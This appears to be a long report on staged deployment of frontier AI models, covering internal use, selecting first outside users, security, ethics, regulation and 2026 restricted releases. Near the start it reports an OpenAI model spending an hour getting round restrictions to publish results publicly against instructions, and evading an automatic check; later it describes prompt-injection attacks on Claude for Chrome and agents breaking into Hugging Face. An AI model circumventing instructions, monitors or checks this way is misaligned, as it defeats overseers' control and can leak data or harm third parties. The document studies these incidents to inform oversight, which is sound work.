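During one internal evaluation, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions, then submitted its results on a public website, following the instructions for a public benchmark instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. The leak revealed only a better way to train a small language model, but customer data would have been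 just as hard to recall.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around an automatic check that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused internal use after these and similar incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

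The replay is modest evidence that the repairs worked. It covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour each time. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or how many failures the safeguards caught. It judged all the missed cases low in severity, but in one the model issued a command that could have stopped every program it had permission to stop on one machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

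A monitor that reads sessions afterwards, as Anthropic's mainly did, works when staff can reverse what the model has done. If the model can publish something or delete the only copy of a file, the monitor needs to be able to interrupt it, as OpenAI's new one can.

### Whether outsiders should know about internal use

Both companies decided for themselves when to publish these accounts and what to include. After a public release, users, researchers and journalists soon supplement the developer's system card with their own findings. Internal use produces almost no such outside evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject, describes internally deployed systems as the ones that AI researchers understand least.

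Kwon and Casper point out that oversight in other dangerous industries begins before a product reaches the public. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies send their trial plans to the FDA before testing begins. They add that internal use shapes later public models, so it matters to people outside the company even if every current product is safe. Charnock and colleagues argue that scrutiny also helps the developer, and cite METR's discovery of new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

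Developers have reasons to object. A report could reveal a new training run to competitors or show an attacker how the safeguards work. News that one company is devoting more computing power to automated research could push its rivals to do the same. Having to publish problems may also discourage a developer from looking for them.

Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections by dividing the information. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the details in confidence. They would have developers report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. If a developer can disclose only a little, they suggest starting with four subjects:

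- the behaviour it monitors for and how it plans to respond
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- the safeguards on internal use
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how

Confidential reports address worries about trade secrets and security fairly well, but developers are still tempted to avoid bad news. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose a false claim. This is too optimistic about problems that nobody has looked for, since a developer can truthfully report that it knows of none. Giving independent evaluators access to models would be a better remedy. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

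### The rules on internal use

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature describes two duties for large developers. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a transparency report, but only before they deploy a model, which Kwon and Casper explain means making it available to a third party.

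The table compares this law with the rules in New York and the European Union, largely following Kwon and Casper's reading.

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Duties concerning internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework that covers risks from internal use; send the state confidential summaries | No definition of "extensive" internal use; summaries without the underlying data |
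| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's, with registration of large developers | The same gaps |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Probably cover systems a developer puts into service for its own use; those who sign the code must assess serious risks throughout a model's life | Detailed reports depend on placing a model on the market; developers judge which changes matter |

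None of these rules requires developers to report internal use to the public as fully as an outside release. Reports can also come too late for a short trial. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card six weeks after wide internal use began, so a regulator on a quarterly schedule might have learned of that use no sooner than the public. Kwon and Casper note that staff can keep adding tools to a model and retraining it between reports, while the developer treats each change as too small to mention.

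Developers often improve a system while using it, so a duty to report every experiment would burden ordinary research. A confidential notice at the start of wide internal use would be easier to justify, since Anthropic already made a formal decision at that point. The duty should also continue after public release. Charnock and colleagues include released models in their definition of internal deployment if staff use them for sensitive work, because releasing a model doesn't end its access to the company's systems.

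### A checklist for internal deployment

The developer should settle four questions in writing before staff begin:

- Who gets access first? Start with a small test group, then add people who do different kinds of work, including some outside engineering.
- Which systems can the model reach? Begin with work that staff can restore from a copy. Keep passwords, training systems and public websites out of reach until the early results justify more access.
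- Who watches? Appoint people who don't depend on the model for their own work, and have them read random sessions as well as flagged ones. Use a monitor that can interrupt the model, and ask an outsider to try to defeat it.
- What stops the trial? List the events that end access, such as an attempt to get round a restriction or an effect on anyone outside the company. Name the person who can cut off access, and decide what evidence that person will need before restoring it.

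## Criteria for choosing the first outside users

After a developer's own staff have used a system for a while, the developer has to decide which outsiders should use it next. This choice affects how likely the trial is to reveal a hazard, and who suffers if one appears.

### Eight questions for a candidate

Similar use, recognition and reporting together determine the detection probability. The other criteria in the table concern a candidate's motives and the damage it could suffer or cause.

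| Criterion | Question for the candidate | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Similar use | Which tasks, files and tools will you give the system in the first month? | A showcase project invented for the trial |
| Recognition | Who will check the results, and against what? | Nobody there could do the task without the system |
| Reporting | Who has to approve a report before it reaches us? | Every report goes through the lawyers |
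| Guarding access | Who will have an account, and who closes it when they leave? | A shared password |
| Absorbing harm | If the system got this badly wrong, how would you recover? | No backup, or work that nobody can undo |
| Bystanders | Who else could the system harm, and do they know? | The candidate has never thought about it |
| Independence | Do you invest in us, supply us or build on our products? | A delay to the launch would cost the candidate money |
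| Gain | What will you use the system for if the trial goes well? | Nothing beyond a joint press release |

How closely a candidate resembles later customers depends more on its tasks than on its industry. A law firm that uses a new assistant only for its newsletter will not find out how the assistant handles contracts. No single candidate has to resemble all later customers. The developer can list the kinds of work it expects people to do with the system, note which candidates do each kind, and look for others to cover any that are missing.

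Users have the most trouble recognizing a failure when it looks like success. An office that has letters translated into a language nobody there can read won't notice a wrong figure in them. People who did the same work by hand until recently can spot such failures more easily, because they know what a good result looks like and have old examples to compare it with.

Specialists recognise more hazards than ordinary users do, but they look for different ones. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to use the company's next models. It suggested that they build tests of dangerous abilities or demonstrate how a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI described the programme as an addition to its formal testing. These researchers are good at provoking a model, but they don't depend on it for their daily work, so they may miss faults that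 a clerk who does would meet within a week.

A candidate's past behaviour is the best guide to how it will report problems. The developer can ask when the organisation last told a supplier about a fault, and what happened next. With some systems, the developer also needs to ask users about problems rather than rely on a report button. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) divides classroom AI into six levels of automation. It calls for a visible way to report problems inside the system when teachers and pupils use it without a researcher present. At the levels where teachers hand over supervision to the software, it calls for researchers to ask about problems actively. The developer of an office agent that works overnight needs to do the same, since nobody is watching when the agent fails.

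A candidate's ability to absorb harm depends on how large a loss it can survive and whether someone can reverse the loss. A large company could survive an error that would bankrupt a small one. But a small design studio that can restore yesterday's copy of a website may be safer than a large company sending irreversible payments.

Bystanders are hard to count when a system can act on the internet. According to METR, in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that nobody had selected for the trial. For such a system, the developer should ask both whom the candidate serves and what an agent could reach from the candidate's network.

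An organisation that has invested in the developer, or built its own product on the developer's models, may hesitate to report problems that would delay a launch. Enthusiasts may hesitate too, even without a financial tie. The developer should also check what a candidate hopes to gain. A candidate with nothing to gain won't use the system, and one that has already promised its board large savings may overlook faults. A good candidate has real work for the system and can do that work another way if the trial ends.

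### A scoring example

Suppose a new office assistant has a hazard that testing missed, and a bank, a small agency and a hospital have offered to try the assistant. Exposure is the chance that a candidate's work triggers the hazard. Recognition is the chance that someone there then realises something is wrong, and reporting is the chance that the developer then hears about it. The detection probability is the product of all three.

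| Candidate | Exposure | Recognition | Reporting | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Small agency with varied work | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Hospital | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

The bank's staff check everything, but they use the assistant only for a few approved tasks, and the legal department withholds half of their reports. The agency overlooks more than half of the failures it encounters, but it is still twice as likely as the bank to reveal the hazard.

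If the results at the bank and the agency are independent, the chance that both miss the hazard is 0.91 × 0.82, or about 0.75, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 0.25.

A second bank would add much less than the agency. Two banks with independent results would reach 0.17, but banks do similar work with similar software. If the hazard occurs either in both banks or in neither, the pair reaches only 0.14. A hundred such banks could not exceed 0.2, because in four cases out of five none of them does the kind of work that triggers the hazard.

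In the earlier two-period example, a pilot was better than never releasing the system only when the detection probability exceeded about 0.38. The bank and the agency together fall short of that. Adding the hospital would raise the total to about 0.50, but the hospital's patients would share the risk. The hospital could instead use the assistant only for purchasing and room bookings. If that halved its exposure to 0.3, its detection probability would be 0.17 and the total for all three about 0.38, which is barely enough. Any hazard that appears only with medical records would also remain hidden.

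The developer could get further by improving the first two candidates. Suppose the bank lets its staff report directly, which raises its reporting from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agency lets the developer's reviewers read some of its sessions, which raises recognition there from 0.4 to 0.7. The bank and the agency would then reach about 0.43 together, without the hospital.

A developer can't know the exposure figure for a hazard that nobody has found, but it can make a rough estimate by checking which failures of its earlier systems each candidate's work would have triggered. Even rough estimates would show that five banks make a poor first group.

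### Why the most careful candidates are often the least typical

The bank has low exposure because it is cautious. Careful organisations approve each use in advance, keep new software away from live data and have a second person check its work. These habits limit damage and help staff recognise failures, but they also prevent many of the situations in which a hazard would appear. Later customers will connect the same assistant to everything and approve its suggestions without reading them.

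Other criteria conflict too. A candidate with close ties to the developer may report problems more often because its staff know whom to call, but it may also be more forgiving of them. A hospital has staff trained to notice errors, but errors there can harm patients. Removing access to sensitive files protects bystanders but also hides any fault that depends on those files.

It is safer for a developer to set minimum standards for security, recovery and the protection of bystanders, and to reject any candidate that fails them, than to add up weighted scores for every criterion. With weighted scores, a candidate's excellent reporting could make up for having no way to protect its patients. Among the candidates that meet the standards, the developer can look for the group most likely to detect hazards. That group will usually include some merely competent organisations, which the developer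 will have to watch more closely.

### Security requirements for outside access

Each outside account gives attackers another way to reach the system. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the work. Their subject is specialist evaluators, but most of the risks also apply to first users:

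- someone steals the model
- someone reconstructs its abilities
- someone tampers with it
- someone gets round its safeguards
- a user exposes confidential material by accident
- an attacker obtains a user's password
- a user keeps access after the work has ended

How much access a user has determines which of these criteria matter most. A customer who can only send requests to a hosted model has little chance of stealing its weights, but can easily lose a password or forget to close an account. If the customer's version has fewer safeguards, one stolen login could lead to serious damage.

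Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving people only the access their work requires, setting an end date for that access, and planning on the assumption that an attacker will get in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that auditors in other industries already accept, including accounts that deactivate automatically and records of who opened what. For a limited preview, a developer could reasonably require personal accounts, an expiry date, an activity log and a promise to report a lost password the same day.

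Strict security can also limit what a trial reveals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that evaluators with little access or time are more likely to miss dangerous abilities, and they note that two outside groups had less than a week to examine the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, if first users can open the system only on a separate laptop with no company files, the trial may be very secure but reveal almost nothing. Small organisations may also be unable to meet security requirements written for banks. The developer can help them by running the system in a workspace it secures itself.

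### The 1,000 first users of Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic chose individuals instead of organisations to try Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It already knew the main danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. In one test, Claude read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and deleted the user's emails without asking.

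According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the company tried 123 such attacks covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such a tool without completely reliable protection.

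Anthropic ran the tests in a mode where Claude took most steps without approval. By default, users chose which sites Claude could visit and confirmed risky actions such as purchases. These controls reduced the danger for users who read the requests before agreeing to them.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave the extension to 1,000 people from a waiting list, all subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic wanted "trusted testers" who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose computers were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked financial sites and advised users to avoid legal and medical ones.

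These choices suited the criteria for limiting harm. They were weaker on similarity to later customers, since people who pay that much and then join a waiting list are probably more experienced and enthusiastic. The pilot also left out much of the work where a hijacked browser would do the most harm, so it could show how attacks appear on ordinary websites but not what happens when an accountant leaves the extension running beside a payroll system.

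The users weren't the only people at risk. An attacker who gets Claude to forward a user's mail also obtains messages from other people, who never joined a waiting list.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the dates on which the company widened access that year. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026).

| Date | Who could use the extension |
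|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, including those for companies |
| 2026 | General availability on paid plans, with Claude able to act without approval for each step |

Anthropic made its first increase after three weeks, from 1,000 users to 10,000. On the same day, it gave Claude the ability to handle longer tasks and keep working after the user switched tabs, so the 9,000 new users began with features that the first 1,000 had not already tried.

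In November, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that could try 100 times in each setting. The attacker's success rate was 10.7% against the older model Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards, and 1.4% against the new Opus 4.5 with improved ones. The company acknowledged that even 1% was a meaningful risk. It later built a harder test from attacks by professional specialists, and these succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available that November. The two tests counted and graded attacks differently, but the gap suggests that the 1.4% rate was low in good part because the first test was easy. On the harder test, no attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 with current safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

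All these figures come from staged attacks, so they don't measure what the first users contributed. Anthropic lists monitoring of real use as one source of its attack library, along with its own automated attackers and outside specialists. The pilot probably helped, but nobody outside the company can tell whether 1,000 users found much that the specialists had missed.

### Tesla's driving score

An older case shows the effect of choosing people by a single measure. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which steers on city streets but needs the driver's full attention. By September 2021, about 2,000 employees and "superfans" had been trying it on public roads for nearly a year, according to Covering Companies' *Tesla expands its self driving tech to drivers despite safety concerns* (2021). These testers knew the cars well, but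 their jobs or enthusiasm gave them reasons to be lenient.

Tesla then let customers who had paid $10,000 for the software apply, and ranked them by a safety score. Drivers lost points for hard braking, following too closely, turning aggressively, triggering collision warnings and misusing the existing driver-assistance system so badly that it switched off. The car site Carscoops reported that only around 1,000 drivers had a perfect score over 100 miles. These drivers received the new version first, in October 2021. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to wait several days "to see how it goes" before giving it to drivers with scores of 99 and below.

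Starting with gentle drivers was a sensible way to limit harm, since they would probably leave themselves more time to correct the software. But the score didn't measure whether a driver would notice a subtle error or report it. It was also an incomplete measure of safety. InsideEVs described a video in which a driver sped, ignored red lights and failed to signal without losing points. Applicants knew about the score and could drive unusually gently for 100 miles to qualify.

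The best scorers were also unlike most of the drivers who would follow them. Someone who keeps a long following distance and takes over early may never see what the software does in the last second before a collision. Admitting lower scorers in steps partly dealt with this, because each new group was closer to the average driver. But that works only if the developer learns enough from one group before admitting the next, and in his announcement Musk named no result that would have stopped the expansion.

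Hetzner (2021) reported in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* that Tesla was preparing to offer the feature to far more owners. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers shared the risk and had no say in it. American regulators were already investigating Tesla's driver assistance at the time.

### What developers owe first users and bystanders

A limited release resembles a medical trial in that people accept a risk so that others can learn from it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment. He drew up a list of sixteen conditions by adapting to technology the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule.

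| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the experiment while respecting privacy. Be able and willing to change or stop it. Contain the risks. Scale up deliberately. Stay flexible and avoid dependence on the technology. Don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment. |
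| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Give participants influence over the experiment. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they benefit especially. Share hazards and benefits fairly. Reverse harm or, where that is impossible, compensate for it. |

The conditions on justice rule out some convenient first users. A charity for homeless people may agree to try a new advice system because it can't afford anything else. Its clients would bear risks on behalf of wealthier customers, who would receive the improved version later. The charity should take part only if its clients have extra protection or stand to gain a great deal from the system.

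An earlier engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger relied mainly on informed consent, which Van de Poel finds inadequate for new technology. A developer often can't identify everyone its system might affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however great the benefit to others. And when the risks are unknown, the information a person would need to consent doesn't exist yet.

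When a system's hazards show only in use, the developer can warn first users that it may fail in unexpected ways, but can't tell them what the failures will be. The developer can tell them who will watch for problems, what would end the trial, how to leave it and who pays for damage, and they can give meaningful consent to those arrangements.

Bystanders can't leave a trial they don't know about. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and adds the other conditions so that a majority cannot sacrifice a few people for its own benefit. Commercial previews rarely have such a body, but a developer can prefer candidates that have something similar, such as a hospital with an ethics committee or a school whose governors include parents. Dekker and colleagues suggest that an ethics committee should pass the decision to a public committee if early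 stages of a trial show people becoming dependent on the technology.

*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* extends van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where staff may use new technology in ways its designers never expected. Employees fall between first users and bystanders, because their employer can sign the agreement for a preview, but an employee who fears for her job is not free to refuse. The developer should ask whether staff can opt out without penalty and report problems without their manager's approval.

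Where bystanders cannot consent, the developer can at least limit what the system does to them. It can require a person to approve any message, payment or decision that affects someone outside the trial. It can also have the candidate tell its customers about the trial, and agree beforehand to compensate them for any harm. Approval by a person makes the trial less like later unsupervised use, so some hazards will go unnoticed. The developer should accept this when strangers would otherwise be the ones to discover those hazards.

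### European rules for trials in real conditions

The European Union has turned some of these principles into law. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a testing scheme supervised by authorities. The provider needs a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, population, locations, duration and monitoring. To write this plan, the provider must decide who its first users will be and why.

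The provider must also obtain informed consent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024), participants must first be told the purpose of the test, any inconvenience it may cause them and how long it should last. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. The Act also requires member states to empower their authorities to carry out unannounced inspections.

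These consent rules give less protection to bystanders, who are harder for a provider to find than participants. The EU AI Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. Someone who applies for a job through a system on trial may well count as a participant, but a person whose name appears in an email that the system reads probably doesn't.

They also apply only to certain kinds of system. Article 60 covers the high-risk uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and AI in certain regulated products. It would usually not cover a general office assistant, even though people could use one for some of the same purposes.

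The EU amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's new *Article 60a* (2026) lets member states permit similar trials for a further group of regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft, once they have adopted frameworks for them. The omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. For now, a developer planning a trial in Europe may find clearer rules for the trial than for the finished product.

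### Giving defenders access first

Security specialists prioritize users differently when a system has strong dual-use capabilities. They recommend differential access, which gives defenders an advantage over attackers, as Project Glasswing did.

Refusing everyone access would protect people only temporarily, because attackers can use openly available models, steal a restricted one or develop their own. If defenders have had no comparable model in the meantime, they will have only their existing tools to counter the new attacks.

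Under this approach, a developer chooses defenders mainly by how many people depend on them and whether they can use the system safely and well. The makers of operating systems and cloud services rank high on both, and a single repair by them can protect millions of customers. Water companies and power stations are just as important but often have few security staff, so a developer may do better to give access to a specialist firm that works for them. Independent security researchers protect no large network of their own, but they can find flaws in widely used software.

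The argument for choosing defenders first is strongest when they can repair the flaws they find before attackers catch up. A software company may fix a flaw within days, while a hospital keeps running the old version for years. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who compare the two versions to see what changed. The developer also has to guess how long its advantage will last, and a rival's release could end it suddenly.

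Choosing defenders as the first users also concentrates power and risk. Large companies with excellent security receive the best tools first, while schools and small towns, which criminals also attack, have to wait. The chosen defenders become more attractive targets, because anyone who breaks into one may gain access to the restricted system. And an identity check cannot show in advance whether a person will use an account for defence or attack.

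Defenders' use of a system reveals little about its hazards in everyday work. A developer that also wants to find those hazards can run two trials at once, giving defenders the full capability under strict security and a more varied group a version with the dangerous abilities switched off. The varied group could find faults in ordinary work without waiting for the defenders to finish their repairs. Its trial would not reveal hazards that depend on the missing abilities, so the developer would need to watch for those again if it restored the abilities.

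## How developers and governments picked first users in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic chose on its own which outsiders could use its most capable model. By the end of June, the US government was taking part in such decisions. Most of that year's restricted releases went to people who defend computer systems, and many of those left out objected to how developers and officials had chosen.

### Project Glasswing

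Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists Anthropic itself among 12 launch partners. The others are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement does not name them.

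Participants were to use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. AWS offered the model on its Bedrock platform, and its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gives the clearest account of the selection rule. Priority went to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software and services affect hundreds of millions of people. AWS said its staff would contact organisations already on the list and mentioned no way to apply.

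This rule suited the programme's aim of giving defenders a head start. But not all the companies on the list were fully independent of Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms, and could have lost sales if the model had gained a bad reputation. This mattered little for patching software, but it would have mattered a great deal if Anthropic had relied on them to judge the model.

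Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Reading ten million tokens of code once would cost $250, but an agent that rereads files and writes out its reasoning for days costs far more. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so participants had shared the credits equally. Without such help, the price would have excluded many of the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

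On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was inviting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included industries that the first had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

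That figure describes the group and is not an entry requirement. Anthropic's announcement does not give the method behind the estimate or the security requirements, so a water company that serves two million people could not tell from the announcement whether it might qualify.

Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced security tools, and the 200 or so participants were at most 0.1% of them. The company thought many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it planned to add more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers. It would not make the model generally available until there were safeguards against misuse that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

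### The June executive order

On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer that takes part can do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
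2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the government is the first outside user and the limited preview comes second. If the preview also lasts a month, ordinary customers could wait two months after the government first gets the model. News outlets often described the 30 days as a period before public release instead, as Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) did.

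The length of the government's period of access was a compromise. Geo News reports that an early draft allowed 90 days, while technology companies had asked for 14. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let a federal centre examine their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The government's part in choosing customers was new. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for that choice, only the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

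Developers welcomed the order at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, thought it was too weak and wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a series of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to only a small group of partners. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI restricted the release at the Trump administration's request and did not name any of the roughly 20 customers.

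The partners were all American organisations, but their overseas employees could also use the models, according to The New Indian Express. Two weeks earlier, by contrast, the government had barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had shut both models off for everyone.

News reports differed on how much control the government had over the list. The Los Angeles Times and NDTV Profit, which carried reports from the Associated Press and Bloomberg, described the partners as government-approved. The New Indian Express, using a report from AFP, wrote that OpenAI had shared their identities with the authorities. OpenAI's announcement also used the word "shared", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Approving the list would let officials remove names as well as see who had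 the model. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether they could remove names.

OpenAI gave two explanations for starting with a small group of users. One was that no evaluation, it said, can cover every product setup or real-world workflow, and that uncertainty about the model's risks called for stronger safeguards and a phased release. The other came from Altman, who wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and was holding a limited preview because the government had asked for one. OpenAI therefore had a reason to learn from a small group, but had not intended to limit access.

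The preview was also short. Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the launch, that the administration had approved a broad release by OpenAI, according to the Center for American Progress. Such a short preview had little chance of revealing a hazard that takes months to develop.

The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so OpenAI was responding to a request rather than following an established procedure. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models, according to a reprint of CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

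### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration completed the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, White House staff went through it with invited companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The order makes the tests of cyber capabilities classified, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that it does not classify the framework.

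Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that covered models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the review. These rules guard against theft and misuse during the preview. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government could be one.

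The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were competing for a status that few of them understood. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments.

Later announcements dealt with safety controls and audits. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on both subjects with the White House (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may make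 a developer's safety claims more reliable, but these commitments do not cover how anyone becomes a trusted partner.

### Access for verified users

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were also offering powerful models through standing trusted-access programmes for vetted customers. Security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and biologists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Other customers can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

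Letting organisations apply helps small ones that Anthropic has not heard of, because they no longer have to wait for an invitation. However, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, which may rule out organisations that cannot leave confidential files with a supplier. The company made a temporary exception for eligible security customers that already had a no-retention agreement.

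On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier of its Daybreak security programme. This tier is for authorised work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. On the same day, OpenAI gave all approved Daybreak Red customers the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA reports that the company planned to give them all GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

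OpenAI released the new model in stages through a trusted-access programme. It rated the new model "Critical" for cyber risk and the older one "High", so most vetted customers started with the older model. Letting a smaller group use the new model for a few weeks could reveal misuse or weak safeguards before the other customers got access.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). This alone is not enough to establish who the first users were or how Google chose them.

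### The selections compared

A dash in the table marks a detail that remains unconfirmed. Prices are for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

| Release | Who chose | Stated rule | Number | Permitted use | Price | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | Builders and maintainers of critical software | 12 named partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 others | Defensive security | $25 / $125, with credits | How Anthropic ranked candidates |
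| Project Glasswing, June | Anthropic, after working with partners, the security industry and the US government | Organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked | About 150 more | Defensive security | — | The security requirements and the method behind the 100-million estimate |
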